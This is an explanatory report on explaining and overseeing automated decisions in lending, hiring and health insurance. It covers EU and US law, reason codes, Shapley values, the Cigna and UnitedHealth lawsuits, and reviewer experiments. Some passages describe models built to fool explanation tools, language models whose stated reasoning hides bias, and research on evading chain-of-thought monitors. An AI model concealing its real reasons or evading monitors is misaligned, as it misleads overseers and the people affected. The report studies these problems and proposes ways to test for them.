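The GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right that also covers decisions made by people who used the output of a high-risk system. It applies to most uses in Annex III, such as lending and hiring, if the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

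If a recruiter rejects a job applicant with the help of ranking software, the employer might have to tell her that the software placed her 140th out of 200 and that the recruiter read only the first 50 applications. This would show that no person had considered her application, though not why the software ranked her so low. It could help her argue that the decision was automated and that she has a right to learn the logic behind it as well.

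Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For ordinary consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive entitles applicants to an explanation that includes the logic of the automated processing, so Article 86 will probably matter more in hiring. Article 86 also depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. Even then, the exemption for models already on the market would apply too.

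### Specific reasons under American law

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. A statement that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a model refused the loan, so she doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a score.

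The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed AI models in two circulars. According to a summary by NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, the CFPB made clear in its 2022 circular that the duty applies equally to decisions based on "black box" models. The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

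In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders may not pick a reason from the checklist on its sample forms unless it accurately and specifically describes why they refused credit. For example, if a model marks an applicant down for her occupation, "insufficient income" would be the wrong reason even though it is on the form. The CFPB does not appear to have withdrawn this circular.

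Circulars are policy statements, so withdrawing one does not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender with a complex model still has to give accurate reasons, and applicants can still sue if it doesn't. But the withdrawal makes it harder to predict how strictly the federal regulator will enforce this duty against lenders that use AI.

### Two correct answers to the same question

A reason code is a short statement of a main factor behind an adverse decision. Even with a traditional scorecard, which just adds up points, the choice of reason code depends on what the lender compares the applicant with.

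Suppose an applicant receives 20 points for credit use (the share of her credit limits that she has borrowed) and 15 for the length of her credit history. The table shows how far she falls short when measured against three standards. The figures for applicants who just passed are the average points of people who scored at or slightly above the minimum.

| | Credit use | Length of history | Main reason |
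|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 | |
| Maximum | 60 (40 short) | 40 (25 short) | Credit use |
| Average of all applicants | 30 (10 short) | 35 (20 short) | Length of history |
| Average of those who just passed | 42 (22 short) | 33 (18 short) | Credit use |

Credit use is the main reason if her points are compared with the maximum, because she could gain the most there. If they are compared with the average, the main reason is the length of her history, where she differs most from other applicants. The choice of comparison affects what she will do next. She may pay off a credit card if the letter names credit use, but she may conclude that she can only wait if it names her short history.

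The official commentary on Regulation B gives the two comparisons with averages as acceptable examples and permits other methods that produce substantially similar results. The comparison with the maximum is not among its examples. A lender that used that comparison could point out that it gives the same answer here as the average of those who just passed, but the lender would have to show that the two methods also agree for other applicants.

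Lenders usually give several reasons, and a letter that listed both factors would avoid the worst of the problem. But when a decision depends on a dozen factors, the method still determines which ones appear in the letter. The lender should choose a method before it sees individual cases and record it in the audit trail. Otherwise an employee could switch methods whenever another one produces a less embarrassing reason.

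### Shapley values

In a learned model, the effect of one factor often depends on the others, so the score is not a simple sum of points. One way to divide such a score among its factors is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

The method starts with a reference applicant and replaces that person's data with the real applicant's, one factor at a time. In the loan example, suppose the reference applicant has debts worth 10% of yearly income and no months of low income, which gives a score of 5.2%. Changing only the debts to the real applicant's 41% raises the score to 7.0%. Changing only the months of low income raises it to 8.3%. Changing both gives the real applicant's score of 11.0%.

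The order matters. If the debts change first, they add 1.8 percentage points, and the income then adds 4.0. If the income changes first, it adds 3.1 points, and the debts then add 2.7. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

- Debts: (1.8 + 2.7) / 2, or about 2.2 points
- Low income: (3.1 + 4.0) / 2, or about 3.6 points

Together they account for the whole difference of 5.8 points, which is one advantage of the method. Low income would be the main reason. According to Hubrig, SCHUFA's new score uses twelve factors. Twelve factors can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, so software usually relies on shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

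Whoever produces the explanation has to choose the reference applicant, just as they have to choose the average or maximum in the scorecard. Mixing two people's data can also create an impossible person, such as a 22-year-old with a thirty-year credit history, and the model's output for that person may mean very little. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved harmlessly on the artificial mixtures that explanation software generates, so the explanations could hide the discrimination. An auditor who suspects a vendor of doing this would have to test the model on real files.

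### Counterfactuals, and where the methods disagree

The statement that steady income and lower debts would have secured automatic approval was a counterfactual explanation. Software can find such an explanation by trying different inputs, so nobody needs to know how the model works inside. The explanation doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the score.

The scorecard example shows how Shapley values and counterfactuals can disagree. In a model that only adds up points, a factor's Shapley value, measured against the average applicant, is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average. This gives −10 for credit use and −20 for length of history, so history is the main reason by this method. If the applicant missed the minimum score by 30 points, even the longest possible history would not be enough, because it would gain her only 25. Lower credit use could gain her up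 to 40, so a counterfactual with a single change must change credit use.

Both answers are correct. The Shapley value describes how she differs from the average applicant, and the counterfactual describes what would have been enough for her to pass. An applicant who wants to improve her chances needs the counterfactual. A regulator checking whether the model penalises young people for their short histories may find the Shapley values more useful.

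Refused applicants do seem to value counterfactuals. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, had people choose between explanations of online advertisements and loan decisions. Participants generally preferred lists of important factors, but they were less averse to counterfactuals after a negative outcome such as a refused loan. They also tolerated explanations with six factors instead of three, and for loans they preferred specific factors to broad categories. These preferences don't show whether participants understood the explanations or could have used them to contest a decision.

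Counterfactuals have their own weaknesses. There are usually several for the same decision, and the lender can choose the one that makes it look best. Unless the software is configured to exclude impossible changes, it may recommend one, such as being five years younger. If an applicant spends a year reducing her debts and the bank retrains its model in the meantime, she may be refused again for a reason that wasn't in the letter. The bank should therefore date the explanation and avoid wording that sounds like a promise.

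### When a language model states its own reasons

If a bank asks a language model to explain its assessment of a loan file, the answer might name plausible factors that had no effect on the recommendation. In experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues, models' explanations often left out the hints that had changed their answers. Other studies have tested situations closer to ordinary business use.

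Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested hiring decisions by language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between demographic groups. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They could infer these characteristics from clues such as a candidate's college. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias, so a reviewer who read only that reasoning would have had no cause to object.

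Problems can occur even without tester bias or a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger, older or otherwise greater than another, then reversed the question. Some models answered yes both times and gave a coherent argument for each answer. Such contradictions appeared in 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The lower rate is encouraging, but the test detects only reasons that lead to contradictions, so a consistently biased model would pass.

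Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve a task without it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing in such tasks. A long calculation of a borrower's future payments might require written reasoning, but a model can probably form a general impression that someone looks unreliable without writing anything down.

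These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so a bank should test the one it uses. Suppose the model recommends refusing 200 applicants and gives irregular income as a reason for 80 of them. The bank replaces each of these 80 incomes with a steady one that has the same yearly total, and runs each file several times to allow for random variation. If the recommendation changes for only 12 people, irregular income was not decisive for the other 68. They may have had other problems that were enough on their own to lead to refusal. The bank can check by removing every stated problem from their files at once. If the model still recommends refusal, a factor missing from the stated reasons is influencing the result.

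It is safer to use the language model only for writing. A conventional model calculates the score, separate software selects the reason codes by a fixed method, and the language model turns the codes into a readable letter. The language model may still soften or distort a reason, but the bank can detect this by having an employee or a simple program compare the letter with the codes, without guessing what happened inside the model.

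### What explainability standards settle

Standards bodies have agreed on much of the vocabulary. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification published in 2025, describes what different groups may want from an explanation and which methods are available. Because applicants and technicians need different information, a bank can use the specification to draft a contract that requires the vendor to supply explanations for both.

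*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the US standards institute NIST, sets out what an explainable system should do. The system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. NIST also separates the accuracy of an explanation from that of the decision. For example, a bank can accurately explain how it reached a bad decision, and a language model can misstate how it reached a good one.

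Neither document specifies whether the bank should compare an applicant with the average or the maximum, how many reasons it should give, or how closely a language model's stated reasons must match the factors that influenced it. Courts and data protection authorities, not these documents, determine whether a letter satisfies Article 15 of the GDPR. The AI Act's presumption of compliance covers only the system, so it doesn't help a deployer with Article 86.

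Two vendors can therefore both truthfully advertise that their explanations follow an international standard and still give the same refused applicant different main reasons. A buyer could compare them by sending both the same fifty refused applications and asking for the reasons, the reference group and the smallest change that would have reversed each decision.

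## Cigna and UnitedHealth: medical reviewers and automated claim denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. The doctor, called a medical director, works for the insurer. Patients insured by Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the country's largest insurers, have sued, alleging that software made these decisions and that the doctors' review was a formality. Neither case has gone to trial, and most of the facts are still disputed.

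### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test not "medically necessary", and one of its medical directors signed the letter. In 2023 two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described the process behind such letters, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

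Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list that pairs certain tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which it considers them necessary. When a bill arrives, software checks whether its procedure and diagnosis codes match a pair on the list. Cigna pays if they do and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director for denial. According to former employees, medical directors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

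The documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of review, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken about 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 78 doctors for the two months.

A doctor who signs a batch of claims may not look at any single one, so the 1.2-second average does not mean that anyone spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. The documents also show that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if this doctor did nothing else for eight hours a day for 40 days, each claim received at most 9.5 seconds on average, which is too little time to read a medical record regardless of how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds.

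The reported costs explain why nobody opened the files. Former executives said that a denial reviewed by a nurse and a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. Before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing all 17,800 claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials were expected to save.

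### What Cigna says and what it has admitted

Cigna says PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. It says the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused service. Cigna also says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way.

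That percentage is compatible with the reported denials. If the 300,000 denials made up the other 6%, Cigna checked about five million claims in those two months. Most claims would then have gone through quickly, as the company says, but many patients would still have been refused.

Cigna and one of its former executives give conflicting accounts of what the doctors did. Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said in a public statement that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

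In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the complaint's allegations about 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each. If PxDx only compares codes with a list, as Cigna says, it contains no learned model and is not an AI decision system, but the doctor's signature still raises the same problem.

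Cigna could argue that it uses medical judgment when it writes the list, and that comparing two codes afterwards requires no further judgment. It points out that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, also refuses claims that lack a suitable diagnosis code. But ProPublica notes that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims and does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna's letter to van Terheyden gave a medical reason, and many states require a doctor to review refusals of that kind.

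His case also shows that a list can miss the reason for a test. His was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency, so he had no earlier diagnosis of one. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. The second doctor made this mistake despite reading the records, so more time per claim would not have been enough by itself.

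### The promise of a medical director

Under the patients' insurance policies, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In the court's view, an insurer that promises a medical director's decision breaks its word if an algorithm decides and the director only "pushes the button".

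This ruling resembles the Amsterdam court's view of Uber's two employees, but it is based on the insurer's own words and doesn't depend on a special law on automated decisions. The judge interpreted the policy but, at this early stage, assumed the patients' allegations were true and did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button.

The judge decided one factual matter, in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the policy applied, and that the company had sent no such letters to three of the six plaintiffs. Those three, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, offered no evidence to the contrary. The court concluded that PxDx had not processed their claims, so they could not sue over its use.

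A letter also weakened the case of another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, who said he had learned about PxDx from the press in 2023. His own complaint mentioned a 2016 letter that referred to PxDx, so the judge dismissed two of his claims as too late and let a third continue. About a month after that ruling, Cigna denied having sent the letter.

The case has since entered discovery. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses are testifying in joint sessions for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask permission to represent all affected patients. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

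### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The UnitedHealth lawsuit is about rehabilitation after a hospital stay for patients with Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

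Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that it used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. The tool, owned by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates the length of the stay. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites press reports about internal naviHealth documents. According to those reports, naviHealth had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

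For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. An employee responsible for 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each would have 1,000 predicted days and a margin of ten days. One patient who needed two extra weeks would exceed that margin, and the employee would have to shorten other stays to compensate. Such a target would put pressure on staff even if nobody told them to follow the prediction for a particular patient.

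UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different role for the tool. It says naviHealth's care coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs care. The roughly 2,000 coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but may not deny it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. According to the memorandum, only these doctors issue denials, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

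A tool could influence coverage this way without deciding it. Suppose two patients recover at the same speed, but nH Predict predicts a 16-day stay for one and a 25-day stay for the other. If the coordinator schedules the first patient's review for day 15 and the second's for day 24, only the first can lose coverage in the third week. A doctor may decide each case independently, but the prediction helped set the review date. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. Whether they can in practice depends heavily on how the company evaluates them.

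The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's promise, in its insurance documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to represent all affected patients and sets the trial-ready date at about 6 December 2027.

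The parties also disagree about damages. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes measuring damages by how much patients overpaid for insurance that allegedly lacked the promised review. In August UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the rule that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. If the plaintiffs' approach succeeds, experts will have to estimate how much human review is worth to the people who pay for it.

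### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

In September 2026, social media posts claimed that nH Predict had a 90% error rate. Potter explains that the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If there were 100,000 denials, patients would have appealed 200 and won 180. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 0.18% of all denials were wrong. How many of the 99,800 unappealed denials were wrong would remain uncertain.

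Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the appealed denials are not a fair sample of all denials. If 10,000 of the 100,000 denials were wrong, and 180 of those patients appealed along with 20 of the 90,000 whom the insurer had correctly refused, the reversal rate would be 90% even though only 10% of all denials were wrong. But this example requires wrongly refused patients to be 81 times as likely to appeal as the others. If half of all denials were wrong, they would need to be only nine times as likely. A high reversal rate therefore doesn't establish how many denials were wrong, but it is a good reason to investigate.

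The result also depends on how many people appeal. Rogin reported for PBS that customers appealed only about 0.2% of 49 million denials by American insurers in 2021. Potter gives a much higher rate for Medicare Advantage, where insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and patients appealed about 12% of the refusals. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed almost one in ten refusals. This is a far more informative minimum than 0.18%, but it covers every kind of treatment, so it is weak evidence about nH Predict.

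In May 2023, according to ProPublica, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers made a similar inference about PxDx in a letter to Cigna. She cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refusals of advance approval, and argued that if Cigna's commercial plans were similar, PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. The comparison is uncertain because PxDx checks cheap procedures after treatment. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials, which would leave 285,000 of every 300,000 unchallenged.

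A reversal does not always mean that the reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal. Justified claims can also fail on appeal, as van Terheyden's did the first time. To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would have to examine a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 400 complete files would give a margin of error of at most about five percentage points.

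### What the companies' records could reveal

An audit trail that recorded what reviewers saw, how long they spent and what they decided would answer many of the disputed questions. At Cigna, the reporters found monthly scorecards showing how quickly each medical director had cleared PxDx cases. According to former Cigna doctors, the case numbers counted denials. They leave out claims the doctors reviewed and decided to pay, so they can't show how often the doctors overrode the software. If the doctors denied 300,000 of 300,200 claims the software sent them, they overrode it in fewer than one case in a thousand. If they denied 300,000 of 400,000, they paid a quarter of the claims, and Cigna's description of a real review would be much more plausible.

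If fifty denials have the same time stamp and the system shows that nobody opened the files, the doctor signed them as a batch without reviewing them individually. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. But if signing a batch of denials takes seconds and approving a claim means opening the file, any reward for speed would favour denial, even if the scorecard treated approvals and denials equally.

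In the UnitedHealth case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company in March to produce performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the goals of nH Predict, on whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It must identify the members of its internal AI Review Board and hand over the board's documents about the tool. It does not have to reveal the source code or the data behind the predictions.

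That is a sensible limit in a dispute about who made the decisions. A performance review could show what happened to an employee who supported a 25-day stay when nH Predict had calculated 16 days, while the source code would show how the tool calculated that number.

A comparison of the predictions with the actual stays will be hard to interpret. If most stays end within a day of the prediction, the staff may be following the tool, or the tool may be accurate. The most useful cases are patients who got an infection or had a fall after the prediction. If their coverage still tended to end on the predicted date, accuracy would be a poor explanation.

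The court also ordered UnitedHealth to produce older documents, because a change in its practices could be evidence. The court cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The tool's effect can't be isolated from this increase, because naviHealth took over the reviews with its own staff and procedures at the same time.

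### New laws on software and medical necessity

California already required a competent licensed professional to make medical denials, and the Cigna plaintiffs rely on that law. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, specifies that an insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other competent professional must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances, which a reviewer who signs a batch of unopened files clearly has not done.

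The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is only a list of codes. The software may not base its determination solely on data about a group, which would rule out ending a patient's care just because similar patients went home after 16 days. State regulators may inspect the tools. But the law sets no minimum review time, and regulators will still need good records to tell whether a doctor considered the patient's history.

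In 2025 Texas prohibited insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", though they may use one for administrative support. Since July 2026 Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical denial individually and exercise independent judgment. Maryland's 2025 law resembles California's but also requires insurers to report whether they used automated tools in their denials.

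State laws don't cover many of the affected patients. Federal law generally prevents states from imposing such rules on Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not have protected Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California. States also can't apply their insurance laws to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Cigna administers many of these plans.

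Since 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. CMS said in guidance that February that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. The guidance does not rule out the use that UnitedHealth describes, in which the prediction helps set the date of a review. CMS proposed further rules on AI later that year but did not adopt them in its final rule of April 2025.

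Another federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers, among others, to publish yearly figures, beginning in March 2026, on the share of advance approval requests they approved, denied and approved after an appeal. These figures make it easier to compare insurers, but they do not cover checks after treatment, such as PxDx, or show how often a doctor disagreed with the software.

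## Tests of whether reviewers correct a system's mistakes

In experiments, researchers know the right answer or plant the mistake themselves, so they can count how often people correct the system. Cigna's scorecards can't show how many wrong denials a more careful doctor would have caught, because nobody has established which denials were wrong.

Two recent experiments in hiring and lending found that reviewers did not reliably correct an AI system's bias. Professionals in one experiment ignored most of the AI's advice, while members of the public in the other copied it almost exactly.

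### Professionals who ignored most of the advice

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). First, 528 people from the general population of Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. On average, they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

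The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy for loans from about 92% to 85%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 participants had no AI, 477 had the generic AI and 474 had the fair AI. Everyone saw the same six facts about each applicant, and those with an AI also saw its grades. Recruiters earned points for each arithmetic problem their hire had completed, and bankers earned what their borrower had repaid. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

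| | Bankers: average points repaid | Recruiters: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Generic AI, participants' choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, if always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI, participants' choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, if always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and having an AI did not help. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have matched that rate by following the AI in one pair out of ten and tossing a coin for the rest. Their earnings are consistent with this, since a banker who followed the generic AI in a tenth of the pairs and earned the no-AI average on the rest would have received about 110 points.

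The professionals had small biases of their own. Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man. By the report's estimates, German participants chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while Italian participants did so about half the time.

The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German participants remained biased against Italians. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the shift towards men as a reversal into discrimination against women, but in their full report the researchers find such a reversal only among male participants.

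Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and they rated the two as equally fair even though they knew which one they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A firm that wants to know how its reviewers use a system should therefore check the event log before surveying them.

The conference paper attributes the results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from software, rather than to automation bias. This matters for how firms and courts interpret override rates. A record of frequent overrides at Uber or Cigna would have supported the claim that people really made the decisions, but these professionals overrode the AI constantly without singling out its bad recommendations.

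The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, although the professionals in the study did reduce the generic AI's influence. Its preference for men would have affected far more choices if they had always followed it, but they reduced the influence of its useful advice just as much.

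The design may underestimate what professionals can do at work. A loan officer can call an applicant or read a letter from an employer, but these participants had no facts that the generic AI lacked. Many had years of experience in lending or recruiting, but probably none in predicting who is good at arithmetic. They received no feedback between choices and earned little, an average of €6.00 for recruiters and €4.40 for bankers. The researchers also did not test the models on separate data, so the study may overstate the AI's advantage.

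### Whose interests the reviewer serves

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each, and seven people took part in group discussions. Interviewees distinguished between their own biases, those of their employers and those of society, but generally put their employer's guidelines ahead of their own view of fairness. One German participant asked whose perspective the reviewer was supposed to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some interviewees would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

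Most interviewees did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. One described a workable rule that lets staff override the AI's risk estimate if they have spoken to the customer and can justify their assessment. Others wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out, because without it they could not tell whether they or the AI had been right.

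A sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but it points to a problem that better training in statistics would not solve. A loan officer may understand a score perfectly and still think that the bank's only concern is defaults. An employer that wants reviewers to catch discrimination has to put that in their instructions and accept that catching it will sometimes cost money.

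### Members of the public who copied the AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested 528 online participants in the United States for *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Each participant screened CVs for four vacancies. The study covered 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

For each vacancy, participants saw five candidates and had four minutes to pick three for an interview. Two of the five were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded trials in which someone chose him. In every remaining trial, participants therefore chose both candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often they chose both white candidates.

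The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its bias. In the severe conditions, it recommended only white or only non-white candidates. In the moderate conditions, it either favored white candidates as much as three real language models did on average, or had the reverse preference. The table shows how often participants gave white candidates the majority.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
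|---|---|---|
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

For high-status jobs, a severely biased AI moved participants' choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. This shows slight resistance, because copying the AI every time would have produced rates of 100% or 0%. Participants did not resist moderate bias, favouring white candidates for these jobs 75% of the time when the AI did so about 74% of the time.

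To test one possible remedy, the researchers gave some participants an implicit association test before they screened CVs and gave it to others afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, for example when white faces share a key with words for high status. Taking it first appeared to make choices less stereotypical. Preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs rose by about 13%.

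The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but no direct comparison between the two orders was significant. This is weaker evidence than the University of Washington's news summary implied when it reported a 13% drop in bias. Test scores also didn't predict people's choices, so any benefit may come from being reminded of stereotypes just before the task. An employer could try a much simpler reminder and measure whether it works as well.

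A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. For high-status jobs, people who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when it severely favoured non-white candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias followed familiar stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. They apparently noticed only the kind of bias they expected. A system can develop preferences that nobody expects, so training reviewers only on well-known stereotypes would leave them unprepared for some biases.

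The experiment made the AI's bias hard for reviewers to detect. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so choosing the AI's favourites was never a mistake about an individual. Discrimination showed only as a pattern across many choices, and each participant saw just one vacancy at each level of bias. An analyst would need about 30 vacancies to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an AI that favours white candidates 74% of the time from a neutral one.

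Most participants were also not hiring professionals, and the task didn't reward good choices. They might have been more critical if the candidates had differed or if they had expected to work with the person they chose. These factors may partly explain why they copied the AI while the European professionals ignored it, but the two designs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. A firm therefore can't assume that its own reviewers will rely on the AI too much or too little, and has to measure whether their overrides improve the results.

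### Managers who overruled older software

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the test was introduced. But managers who more often passed over higher-rated applicants made hires who left sooner. If these managers had overruled the test mainly because they had information it didn't capture, their hires should have stayed longer.

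Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override software that recommended stocking decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they helped with products whose sales were still growing. The merchants may have known about demand that past sales did not yet reflect.

These studies have an advantage over laboratory experiments because the managers had experience, knew their business and lived with the results. However, the studies measured outcomes for the employer. A manager might hire an applicant rated yellow to give them a chance, knowing they could leave sooner, and the 2018 study would count that as a worse hire. Neither study tested whether managers catch discrimination or protect the person affected by a decision.

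### Recruiters who did improve the list

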